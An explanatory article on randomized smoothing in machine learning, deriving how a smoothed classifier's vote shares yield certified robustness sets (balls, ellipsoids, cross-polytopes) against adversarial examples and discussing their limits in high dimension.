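# Base certificates in randomized smoothing: how a smoothed classifier guarantees its prediction over a set of inputs, and how such guarantees combine

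## What does it mean to certify a smoothed classifier's prediction?

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique that turns an ordinary classifier into one whose predictions come with a proof of stability. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. If that label leads the others by a large enough margin, one can construct a base certificate, which is a proof that the smoothed classifier would return the same label for every input in a set of altered versions of the original.

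Neural networks need such proofs because a network that labels ordinary photographs well may mislabel one of them after a change too small for a person to notice. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard example, in which a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car recognise it as a yield sign. High accuracy on a test set gives little assurance against such attacks, because the test images are ordinary, while an attacker searches the images close to a given input for one that the network mislabels.

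"Neighbourhood" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. The perturbation model is the set of altered inputs x' from which the attacker may choose, given the original x. In most of this literature it is

B(x) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

where ε is the attacker's budget and p fixes how to measure the change. With p = 2 (written ℓ₂) the measure is ordinary straight-line distance over all the pixel values, with p = 1 it is the sum of the changes, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single change. Some attacks call for a count of the changed pixels instead. The sticker is small by that count, while a shift in lighting touches every pixel and is small only in the ℓ∞ sense. For a feeling of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an ℓ₂ budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255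 grey levels, or 100 pixels by 25, or 1000 pixels by 8.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences, that the attacker in this work usually has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, but the restriction to B(x) limits which attacks the proof covers. Some real attacks can't be sensibly described as a small distance, and a proof about B(x) doesn't apply to them.

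### Tested defences and proven ones

Most defences against adversarial examples are evaluated empirically, by running known attacks and reporting how much accuracy remains. Such reports have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients, the slope information that attack algorithms follow. This made standard attacks fail, but adversarial examples still existed, and attacks designed for these defences could find them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds ten detection methods and thirteen later defences, all of which failed against attacks adapted to them.

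Something similar happens outside image classification. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested three attacks against eight defences of a language model. In 8 of the 24 pairings, the untailored attack did better than the version tailored to the defence, so even a tailored attack does not reliably show the worst case.

A few empirical defences have held up, most notably adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). But as Cohen and colleagues stress, when an attack fails, we know only that this particular attack found nothing. A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for every input in a set, including inputs no attack has tried. Attacks and certificates together bound a model's accuracy under attack. If an attack defeats the model on 40 per cent of test images, that accuracy is at most 60 per cent, and if certificates cover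 correct predictions on 45 per cent, it is at least 45 per cent.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed alteration of the input would flip. It is complete if, whenever it declines to certify a prediction, such an alteration exists. Randomized smoothing is sound, apart from a small failure probability that comes from sampling the votes (0.1 per cent in most of the experiments of Cohen and colleagues), but it is not complete. When it declines to certify, either the prediction is fragile or the method is too loose to show that it isn't. Complete certification of neural networks is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as networks grow, and by 2019 no exact method had gone past networks of about 100,000 activations. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it doesn't examine the inside of the network.

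### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Two classifiers are in play, and the guarantee belongs to only one of them. The base classifier g is the ordinary model. The smoothed classifier f is defined from g by

f(x) = the label y for which P[ g(x + noise) = y ] is largest

where the noise is, in the standard version, Gaussian with the same strength σ in every coordinate. The probability attached to the winning label is its vote share, q. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) is explicit that the method certifies f instead of certifying g directly. (Papers disagree about the letters. That one writes g for the base classifier and f for the smoothed one, while Cohen and colleagues, and also *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), have them the other way round.)

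The smoothed classifier f can be robust even when the base classifier g is not. Suppose the input is a single number, and g returns "cat" everywhere except in an interval of width 0.01 just to the right of x, where it returns "dog". A tiny change to x can then flip g's prediction. If we smooth g with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, fewer than 1 per cent of the noisy copies of any input land in that interval, so f returns "cat" everywhere. In realistic cases, too, the noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it drowns them out.

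The word "base" has two senses here. The base classifier is the model from which f is built, but a base certificate is a statement about f itself, used as a building block for larger certificates.

### The guaranteed set

A base certificate for a prediction f(x) = y is a set H of altered inputs such that f(x') = y for every x' in H. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition for models with many outputs, with one set for each output. For a single prediction, one set is enough.

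The definition doesn't specify the noise, the shape of H or how to find it. The set containing only x qualifies but is useless. Every subset of a valid H also qualifies, so a cautious calculation that returns too small a set is still correct. The hard part is making H large. With equal Gaussian noise in every coordinate, H is a ball around x whose radius, called the certified radius, grows with σ and q.

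The certificate does not establish whether f keeps its label at an input outside H. Such an input need not be an adversarial example, and f need not change its label at the edge of H. In the cat-and-dog case, f never changes its label, but the vote share at x is slightly below 1 and the standard calculation returns a finite H. That calculation uses only the vote share, so it has to allow for every base classifier that would have produced the same share, including some far worse than g.

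Certifying a prediction against a given attacker requires showing that the whole perturbation model lies inside H, since the attacker can choose any input in the model. When H is an ℓ₂ ball and the attacker has an ℓ₂ budget ε, the prediction is certified if ε is smaller than the certified radius. When the attacker's budget is in a different norm, H may contain the whole perturbation model only if that budget is very small. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and shifting each by δ moves the image an ℓ₂ distance of about 388δ. An ℓ₂ ball of radius 1.0 therefore contains an ℓ∞ attacker's whole set only if the attacker can change each number by at most about two thirds of one grey level.

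On a test set, the defender has the clean input x, but in use the defender has only the received input, which an attacker may already have altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to compute the certificate around the received input and trust the label if the guaranteed set includes every original that the attacker could have turned into that input. The smoothed classifier then gives the received input and the original the same label, so any attack failed to change the prediction. With ordinary distances, the possible originals form a ball of the same radius, centred on the received input. With other attacks, the set may have to change. For example, if the attacker can insert words into a text, the defender's set must cover deletions.

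### Certified, and possibly wrong

The definition does not depend on the true label, so a certified prediction can be wrong. If f misclassifies a wolf as a husky, a base certificate guarantees that f predicts husky for every input in H.

Smoothed classifiers often make certified predictions that are stable but wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1000 classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70.06 per cent of a smoothed classifier's predictions at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.14, but only 56.08 per cent were both certified and correct, so about one certified prediction in five was wrong. The proportion depends on the task and the radius. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of small images in ten classes, Lecuyer and colleagues found that 93.9 per cent of the predictions certified beyond a radius of 0.05 were correct.

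The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test predictions that are correct and also certified at a stated budget. At a budget of zero it reduces to ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet, choosing for each radius the noise level that served it best:

| ℓ₂ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
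| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Since the noise level changes from row to row, no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in the third column. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. At radius 0.5, the gap between the two accuracies is 18 points. It consists of correct predictions for which the method found no sufficient certificate, and an unknown part of them may be robust. The certified accuracies are still modest. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that certified radii are typically smaller than alterations people cannot see. If so, even a good score in the first row leaves many invisible attacks uncovered.

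The guarantee holds only if f is the classifier in use. A developer who certifies f on a test set but then runs g once on each incoming image to save time has no guarantee, because the sliver is still there. Developers may be tempted to do this because f is slow. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, certifying one ImageNet prediction with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds, although 100 copies and 0.15 seconds were enough to obtain a label alone. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still describe tens of thousands of copies per input as typical and treat the computation required as an obstacle to deployment.

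One way to reduce the computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a faster test, calibrated so that, on average over future inputs, it approves a flipped prediction at most a chosen fraction of the time. With that fraction set at 5 per cent, the test approved 56.11 per cent of ImageNet predictions. It took one run of the model, compared with 1950 for the certificate, though choosing the label still took 50 runs. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for many users, but any one approval may be false, because the test only limits how often that happens on average. A base certificate, by contrast, applies to the individual prediction and covers every x' in H.

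### Origins, and two uses of the set

Several groups had tried voting over noisy copies as a heuristic before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer and colleagues did so in 2018 with PixelDP, which uses differential privacy, a theory of how to randomise a computation on a database so that changing one row can shift the distribution of answers only slightly. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the rows. If noise makes the average scores insensitive to small changes in the pixels, and the top label leads by a wide enough margin, then no small change can alter the prediction. This gave the first certified defence at the scale of ImageNet, with 59 per cent certified accuracy against ℓ₂ attacks smaller than 0.09. Later that year, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy inequalities with Rényi divergence,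 a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and proved a larger radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues named the method randomized smoothing and proved the largest radius for Gaussian noise that anyone can derive from the vote shares alone. They reached 49 per cent certified accuracy at radius 0.5, a large improvement on the PixelDP figure. Some of that improvement may be due to a different network and different training, but when they applied all three bounds to their own smoothed ImageNet classifier, theirs still certified the most.

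The simplest use of H is to guarantee a single prediction. One checks whether B(x) lies inside H and acts on the label if it does. Lecuyer and colleagues imagined a person stepping in when the check fails. This use requires only the yes-or-no result of the check, not the whole set H.

The other use is to pass H to a procedure that combines many certificates, which needs the set itself. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, and an attacker who wants to change many of those labels must do so with a single altered image. An image outside H for one pixel's label may be inside H for another's. A yes-or-no answer for each label loses that information. With the sets, one can count how many contain each candidate x' in B(x) and find the lowest count. At least that many labels stay the same for every image in B(x), and this bound is a collective certificate.

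## How do votes under noise yield a guaranteed set of inputs?

A certificate covers infinitely many altered inputs, yet the defender runs the base classifier g only on noisy copies of x. This is enough because adding noise to x or to a nearby input x' produces many of the same images with almost the same probabilities, so g must return a similar mix of labels in both cases. Deriving a certificate means calculating how similar the two mixes must be.

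Suppose that g returns the label y on a share q of the noisy copies of x, with q above one half. We treat q as exact for now, although in practice we estimate it from a sample. The smoothed classifier f also returns y at x' if g returns y on more than half of the noisy copies of x'. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about g except q, so they consider every classifier that returns y on the same share of the noisy copies of x, and look for the one that returns y least often on noisy copies of x'. If even this worst classifier returns y on more than half of those copies, then g does too.

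### The worst classifier is a half-space

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst classifier. It comes from statistical testing, where someone must decide from a single sample which of two distributions produced it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule for a given rate of false alarms depends only on the likelihood ratio, the sample's probability density under one distribution divided by its density under the other.

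Here the two distributions are those of the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x'. For any image z, let L(z) be its density around x' divided by its density around x. The worst classifier assigns the label y to a region that contains a share q of the noise around x and as little as possible of the noise around x'. We can build this region by adding images in order of L, lowest first, until it holds a share q of the noise around x. Let S be the finished region and t the value of L at which we stop.

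No other region with the same share q at x has a smaller share at x'. Compared with S, any other classifier with share q at x gives the label y to some images outside S and withholds it from some images inside. These two groups have equal probability under the noise around x, because S and the region the classifier labels y both have probability q there. Under the noise around x', each image in the outside group is more than t times as likely as it was around x, and each image in the inside group is at most t times as likely. Replacing the inside group with the outside group therefore can't lower the share at x'.

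For Gaussian noise of strength σ in every coordinate, the ratio is

L(z) = exp( [ 2(x' − x)·(z − x) − ‖x' − x‖² ] / 2σ² )

L depends on the image z only through the product (x' − x)·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of x'. All images with L below a given value therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x', so S is a half-space. Its boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(q) from x for S to hold a share q of the noise around x. Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90 per cent of standard normal draws fall below 1.28.

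Now move the centre of the noise from x to x'. The centre comes closer to the boundary by exactly the distance moved, and the worst classifier's share becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖x' − x‖₂ / σ )

This falls to one half when x' reaches the boundary. The prediction is therefore safe at every x' closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(q)

The direction of x' has dropped out of the formula, so the guaranteed set H is a ball and R is its certified radius.

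With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At a distance of 0.5 from x, the worst classifier still returns y on 61 per cent of the noisy copies. At 0.7 its share is 45 per cent, and the certificate no longer applies. For the same noise, other vote shares give these radii:

| Vote share q | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
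| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The radius is infinite only when the vote share q is exactly 1. Gaussian noise can reach every input, so the classifier must then return y almost everywhere.

Doubling σ would double every radius in the table if the vote shares stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify, so the top class's share usually falls. The theorem holds however g was trained, but the radius is useful only if g can classify noisy images. Training only on clean photographs doesn't prepare it for them, so Cohen and colleagues add noise of the same strength to the training images.

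The certified radius can be much smaller than the distance over which the prediction actually holds. In the earlier cat-and-dog case, f never changes its label, yet with σ = 0.5 the vote share at x is 0.992 and the certified radius is about 1.2. The formula can't give a larger radius, because a half-space with the same vote share has its boundary about 1.2 from x.

### The runner-up, and why no larger ball is possible

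With more than two labels, y can win without a majority. Let q₂ be the share of the runner-up, the label that g returns second most often. The worst case now involves two half-spaces: one, facing away from x', where g returns y, and another on the side of x' where g returns the runner-up. As the noise moves towards x', Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share falls by ‖x' − x‖₂/σ and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's share rises by the same amount. The gap closes twice as fast, so

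R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

If the runner-up has only 3 per cent of the votes in the case above, the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.79. A label with 45 per cent of the votes and a runner-up at 20 per cent gets a radius of 0.18, while the simpler formula would certify nothing. Most experiments still use the simpler formula, which sets q₂ = 1 − q, because it requires estimating only one share.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this result is tight. For any x' farther away than R, the half-spaces define a base classifier that has exactly the measured shares at x but a different winning label at x'. We can't rule out this classifier from the shares alone, so no guarantee based only on them can include x'. Such a guarantee therefore can't extend beyond the ball in any direction.

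The provable radius R equals the true radius when g is a linear classifier with two labels. Smoothing then leaves g's predictions unchanged, and R is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. For any other g, the true radius is usually larger than R, partly because the proof uses a different worst-case classifier for each direction. If a half-space classifier's smoothed prediction changes just beyond R to the right of x, it never changes to the left, so no single g is the worst case in every direction.

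### The same recipe for other noise

Nothing in the argument before the formula for L(z) depends on Gaussian noise. For any smoothing distribution, one can solve

minimise P[ h(x' + noise) = y ] over all classifiers h with P[ h(x + noise) = y ] = q

and certify x' if the minimum exceeds one half. The guaranteed set H consists of all x' that pass. (Strictly, h may also answer at random, which matters when many images share the same likelihood ratio.)

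Suppose the input x is a single number and the noise is uniform between −λ and λ. If x' lies a distance s to the right of x, with s below 2λ, the noisy copies fall into three zones. Only x can produce the values at the left end, only x' can produce those at the right end, and both produce those in the middle with equal density. The worst classifier returns y on the whole left end, which holds s/2λ of the noise around x and none of the noise around x'. It gets the rest of its share q from the middle and never returns y at the right end. Its share at x' is therefore q − s/2λ, which is above ½ when s is less than 2λ(q − ½). This limit is the certified radius, and it equals 0.8 when λ = 1 and q = 0.9.

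*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends the exact calculation to broad classes of noise, including discrete noise. For high-dimensional inputs and unusual noise, however, it may be hard to calculate how much probability lies at each value of the likelihood ratio. One can instead summarise the difference between the two noise distributions in a single number, called a divergence, and use it to bound the change in the vote. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) generalises this approach to arbitrary smoothing distributions.

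Bounding the vote share with a divergence usually gives a smaller guaranteed set than the exact calculation. The simplest divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. "g returns y" is such an event, so the vote share at x' is at least q minus the total variation distance. For uniform noise that distance is s/2λ, and the bound is exact. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the bound certifies a radius of only 0.52, while the exact radius is 0.64. The certified radius is smaller because the bound subtracts the largest difference over all events, and the event with that difference generally doesn't have probability 0.9 under the noise around x.

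### What further measurements buy

Measuring more about g can also enlarge H. Each further measurement adds a condition that h must satisfy in the minimisation. This leaves fewer candidates, so the minimum can only rise or stay the same.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient of the vote share at x, which measures how fast and in which direction the share changes. One can estimate it from the same noisy copies and labels, without looking inside g. For a given q, the gradient is steepest when g returns y on a half-space. If the measured gradient is gentler, this case is ruled out, and the worst remaining candidate for the ℓ₂ radius returns y in a slab between two parallel planes. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, for example, a gradient of zero would centre the slab on x and raise the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.82.

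A steep gradient instead helps by extending H farther in some directions than in others. At the maximum steepness, g must be a half-space facing a known direction, and H becomes an entire half-space, although the distance to its nearest edge is still R. In general, H is convex and extends farthest in the direction in which the vote share rises, so the gain depends on which perturbations the attacker can make. In experiments by Mohapatra and colleagues, certified accuracy rose only marginally against general ℓ₂ attacks, but substantially against ℓ₁ attacks and against ℓ₂ attacks confined to the red channel of an image.

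The number of noisy copies needed limits the method. Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, where a few summary measures of the gradient suffice, and use 200,000 and 1.25 million copies respectively. ℓ∞ attacks require estimating the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the number of copies this takes still grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

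Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, instead measure g's vote share under a second noise distribution. The prediction still comes from the original noise, and the second vote only rules out classifiers that g could otherwise have been. For instance, a half-space with a share of 0.9 at σ = 0.5 would have a share of 0.945 at σ = 0.4, so if g's measured share at σ = 0.4 is 0.99, g can't be that half-space. The worst remaining classifier returns y wherever the density around x' is below a weighted sum of the two densities around x, and a numerical search finds the weights that reproduce both measured shares.

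They compared this with the standard calculation, using 100,000 noisy copies for each method and splitting their own method's copies equally between its two votes. For networks trained with plain noise augmentation, certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 2.0 rose from 13.7 to 18.7 per cent on ImageNet and from 4.1 to 6.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. These gains apply to a modified Gaussian noise that suits the method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with stronger training and the standard certificate, did about as well or slightly better. Zargarbashi and colleagues still used the simple formula in 2026 as the reference certificate that their test approximates with less computation.

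### The limits in high dimension

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(q) doesn't contain the number of coordinates d, but by the same conversion between norms as before, an ℓ₂ ball of radius R guarantees only an ℓ∞ budget of R/√d, which shrinks as d grows. A common benchmark in computer vision lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, covering this attack takes an ℓ₂ radius of about 12. Even at a vote share of 0.999, σ would have to be about 3.9, almost four times the whole range from black to white. For CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3072 numbers each, σ = 0.56 would be enough at the same vote share.

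Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. They were right for ℓ₁, where Laplace noise works, and for attacks that change a limited number of coordinates. Three papers from 2020 proved strong limits on such guarantees for ℓp norms with p above 2, including ℓ∞.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise that one adds in the same way to every input. They require it to protect every possible base classifier. Whenever the winner's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than a gap γ, the smoothed label must stay the same within an ℓₚ distance ε. Any noise that achieves this for p ≥ 2 has an average squared size per coordinate of at least

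(ε² · d^(1−2/p) / 800) · (1 − γ)/γ²

For p = 2, the bound doesn't depend on the dimension d. For p = ∞, it grows in proportion to d, so the typical noise on each pixel must grow like √d. When p is above 2, the noise must grow with d in at least 99 per cent of the coordinates, so one can't confine the extra noise to a few unimportant pixels.

The proof uses the requirement that the guarantee hold for every g. If an allowed shift changed the noise distribution by more than γ in total variation, the smoothed version of a classifier g that detects the shift would violate the guarantee. So every allowed shift must leave the noise distribution almost unchanged. In one dimension, no interval as long as the shift can then hold much of the probability, so the noise must spread over many such intervals. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the input by a distance of about ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular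 directions. The noise must be wide in all of these directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared widths add up.

Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ₂ radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞ attacks. Kumar and colleagues reach a similar limit for ℓ∞ attacks, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches one for ℓₚ attacks with sufficiently large p. Mohapatra and colleagues summarise the common finding as a limit on smoothed classifiers that keep a high standard accuracy, whose certified ℓₚ radius can't shrink more slowly than d^(1/p − 1/2). This limit holds even when the noise can be chosen freely. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* also determines the best noise for a given attacker when the vote share is barely above one half. The contours of this noise have the shape of a "Wulff crystal", a body derived from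 the attacker's set.

These theorems show how fast the required noise grows with dimension, but they don't show that ℓ∞ certificates are impossible at today's image sizes. With d = 150,528, ε = 8/255 and a gap of 0.8, the bound of Blum and colleagues requires a typical noise of only about 0.24 per pixel value, which ImageNet classifiers tolerate. Gaussian noise with the same gap would need a σ of about 9.5, and the theorem doesn't settle whether some other noise could work at a level between those two values.

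Whether more noise makes a classifier useless also depends on the data. Cohen and colleagues point out that a photograph at a higher resolution stays recognisable under stronger noise. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of pixels by 16, and averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter. One can then use a σ four times as large, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This works as long as the extra pixels repeat information already in the image, but not when they carry fine detail that the classifier needs. In practice, Li and colleagues report that certified ℓ₂ radii are similar on datasets with very different image sizes.

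The theorems don't apply to methods that measure more than one vote share, because those methods' guarantees need not hold for every g with a given share. The theorems also don't cover noise that varies from input to input, but such noise raises other problems. Mohapatra and colleagues give the most general argument. Under Gaussian noise, the vote share is such a smooth function of the input that its value and all its derivatives at x determine it everywhere. Knowing them all would be enough to compute exactly where y keeps a majority, with no loss in any dimension. But the argument assumes unlimited measurements, and even the first derivative takes a lot of computation to estimate.

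Li and colleagues use a second noise distribution to get a more concrete result. In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, which is 194 for an ImageNet image at σ = 0.5. The worst half-space for q = 0.9 has its boundary only 0.64 from x, so it mislabels many images whose noise is shorter than usual. Li and colleagues assume that g makes no mistakes when the noise is shorter than some typical length. Their tests suggest that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this assumption for a significant portion of inputs. A second vote with only such shorter noise then rules out the half-space. For sufficiently large d, and with their modified Gaussian noise, they prove an ℓ₂ radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for every such d.

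The proof needs the second vote to be exactly unanimous, and no finite sample can establish that. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the label y, the true share is above 0.9999 with 99.9 per cent confidence, but it may still be below 1. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, even this small uncertainty quickly suppresses the radius's growth with √d, although the radius stays larger than the standard one and increases with the number of samples.

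## What shapes can the guaranteed set take?

Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate makes the guaranteed set H a ball. Anisotropic noise, whose strength differs between coordinates, stretches H in the directions that receive more noise. Other kinds of noise give H corners, or make it the set of inputs an attacker can reach by flipping a limited number of bits. We need a common way of writing these sets down to combine many of them in one calculation.

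### One inequality for every certificate

In their work on localized smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues propose a common form, which they call the base certificate interface. A base certificate fits the interface if its guaranteed set is

H = { x' : Σ_d w_d · |x'_d − x_d|ᵖ < η }

for some non-negative weights w_d and a non-negative threshold η. The sum runs over the coordinates d of the input, and p is the same as in the attacker's norm. The weight w_d measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in coordinate d, and η measures its overall robustness. When p = 0, a coordinate contributes its full weight if it changes at all and nothing otherwise, so the sum is a weighted count of changes.

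A ball of radius R has this form, with p = 2, all weights equal to 1 and η = R². Multiplying the weights and the threshold η by the same positive number does not change H, so the same set can be written with different weights and thresholds. Schuchardt and colleagues choose weights that depend only on the noise, so the votes affect only η. Predictions smoothed with the same noise then have the same weights and differ only in η.

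Let b_d = |x'_d − x_d|ᵖ be the part of the budget that the attacker uses on coordinate d. An attacker with budget ε can choose any non-negative amounts b_d that add up to at most εᵖ, and the certificate holds as long as Σ w_d·b_d is below η. This form is convenient because both conditions are linear in b, even when the distances themselves are squared. Against a single prediction, the attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, so the prediction is safe if that weight times εᵖ is below η. Against many predictions, an optimiser can search for the b that violates as many of the inequalities as possible. The search needs only w and η for each prediction and works the same way whatever method produced them.

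The form uses only the absolute size of each change, so it rules out any H that is not symmetric about x in every coordinate. Gaussian noise that is correlated between coordinates gives a tilted ellipsoid, which lacks this symmetry. The higher-order certificates of Mohapatra and colleagues also lack it, because they extend farther on the side where the vote share rises. Any subset of a valid H is valid, so one can still use such a certificate by finding a symmetric set inside it, but this gives up part of the guarantee.

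### Ellipsoids from Gaussian noise

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with strength σ_d in coordinate d. If we divide each coordinate by its own σ_d, the noise has strength 1 everywhere. The base classifier g now acts on rescaled inputs, but the standard theorem holds for any classifier, so the guaranteed set in the new coordinates is a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(q). In the original coordinates it is

Σ_d (x'_d − x_d)² / σ_d² < Φ⁻¹(q)²

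which fits the interface with w_d = 1/σ_d² and η = Φ⁻¹(q)². This is an ellipsoid that extends a distance σ_dΦ⁻¹(q) from x along coordinate d.

For an input of two numbers with noise levels 0.25 and 1.0 and a vote share of 0.9, the weights are 16 and 1, the threshold is 1.64, and the ellipse extends 0.32 in the first coordinate and 1.28 in the second. The certificate covers an attack that changes the first number by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.64 is below 1.64. It doesn't cover a change of 0.4 in the first number alone, although that attack is about half as long.

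*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result by bounding how fast the vote share can change. In the rescaled coordinates, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's share by at most 1, which gives the same radius as the standard theorem.

Whether an ellipsoid is better than a ball is less obvious. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its set contains the other's. Often neither set contains the other, so they also compare volumes using a "proxy radius", which for an ellipsoid is the radius of a ball with the same volume. In the two-number example, the proxy radius is 0.64, the same as the certified radius under equal noise of 0.5. But the largest ball inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.32, so the ellipse gives a weaker guarantee against an ordinary ℓ₂ attacker, who can perturb the input in any direction.

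Eiras and colleagues choose the noise levels for each test input, aiming for the largest region that still contains the best ball they can get by tuning a single level. The ordinary proof assumes that x and x' receive the same noise, so they also store the regions they have certified and check new inputs against them. For an ImageNet classifier trained with plain noise, the average certified ℓ₂ radius was 1.23 with one tuned level and 1.81 with separate levels, and the average proxy radius of the ellipsoids was 1.98. Some images that only the ellipsoids covered were practically indistinguishable from the originals.

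With uniform noise and an ℓ₁ attacker, the average certified radius on ImageNet hardly changed, from 0.729 to 0.730, while the average proxy radius doubled to 1.51. In 150,528 dimensions, doubling the proxy radius multiplies the volume by 2 to the power 150,528. This extra volume hardly affects an attacker who can concentrate on the weakest coordinate. It becomes useful when the attacker can't do that, for instance when they have to change many predictions at once and those predictions have different weak coordinates.

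### Diamonds from uniform noise

Uniform noise with half-width λ_d in coordinate d spreads the noisy copies of x evenly over a box. Moving from x to x' shifts the box. As in one dimension, the worst classifier's share falls from q by exactly the fraction of the box that no longer overlaps. While the boxes still overlap, the overlapping fraction is

Π_d ( 1 − |x'_d − x_d| / 2λ_d ) ≥ 1 − Σ_d |x'_d − x_d| / 2λ_d

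The share at x' is therefore at least q minus the sum on the right, and it stays above one half as long as

Σ_d |x'_d − x_d| / λ_d < 2q − 1

This gives w_d = 1/λ_d, η = 2q − 1 and p = 1. In two dimensions H is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the higher-dimensional version is called a cross-polytope.

Replacing the product by a sum makes the guaranteed set slightly smaller. With q = 0.9 and λ = 1 in both of two coordinates, the inequality allows equal shifts of up to 0.40 in each, while the exact overlap allows 0.45. The exact set bulges outwards between the corners of the diamond, which no choice of weights can reproduce. The two sets meet at the corners, so the exact calculation wouldn't give a larger ℓ₁ ball.

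Schuchardt and colleagues print a different threshold for uniform noise, η = Φ⁻¹(q), and attribute it to *ANCER*. This threshold can't be right, because with λ = 1 and q = 0.99 it would allow a shift of up to 2.33 in one coordinate. The boxes stop overlapping at a shift of 2, and beyond that the votes at x give no information about how g classifies the noisy copies of x'. The printed threshold is too large for every vote share between one half and 1. At q = 0.6, for example, it is 0.25 and should be 0.20.

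In *ANCER* itself, the threshold for uniform noise is the gap between the winner's share and the runner-up's, which is 2q − 1 if the runner-up has all the remaining votes. The code that Eiras and colleagues published computes the same value. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* provides an independent check for noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a symmetric, log-concave density. For such noise, the largest provable ℓ₁ radius is the q-quantile of the noise in one coordinate, which is λ(2q − 1) for uniform noise and Φ⁻¹(q) for standard Gaussian noise. The mistake doesn't affect the image segmentation experiments of Schuchardt and colleagues, which use Gaussian noise.

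The same theorem shows how the choice of noise affects the ℓ₁ radius. Scaling each kind of noise to a standard deviation of 1 gives these radii:

| Vote share q | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
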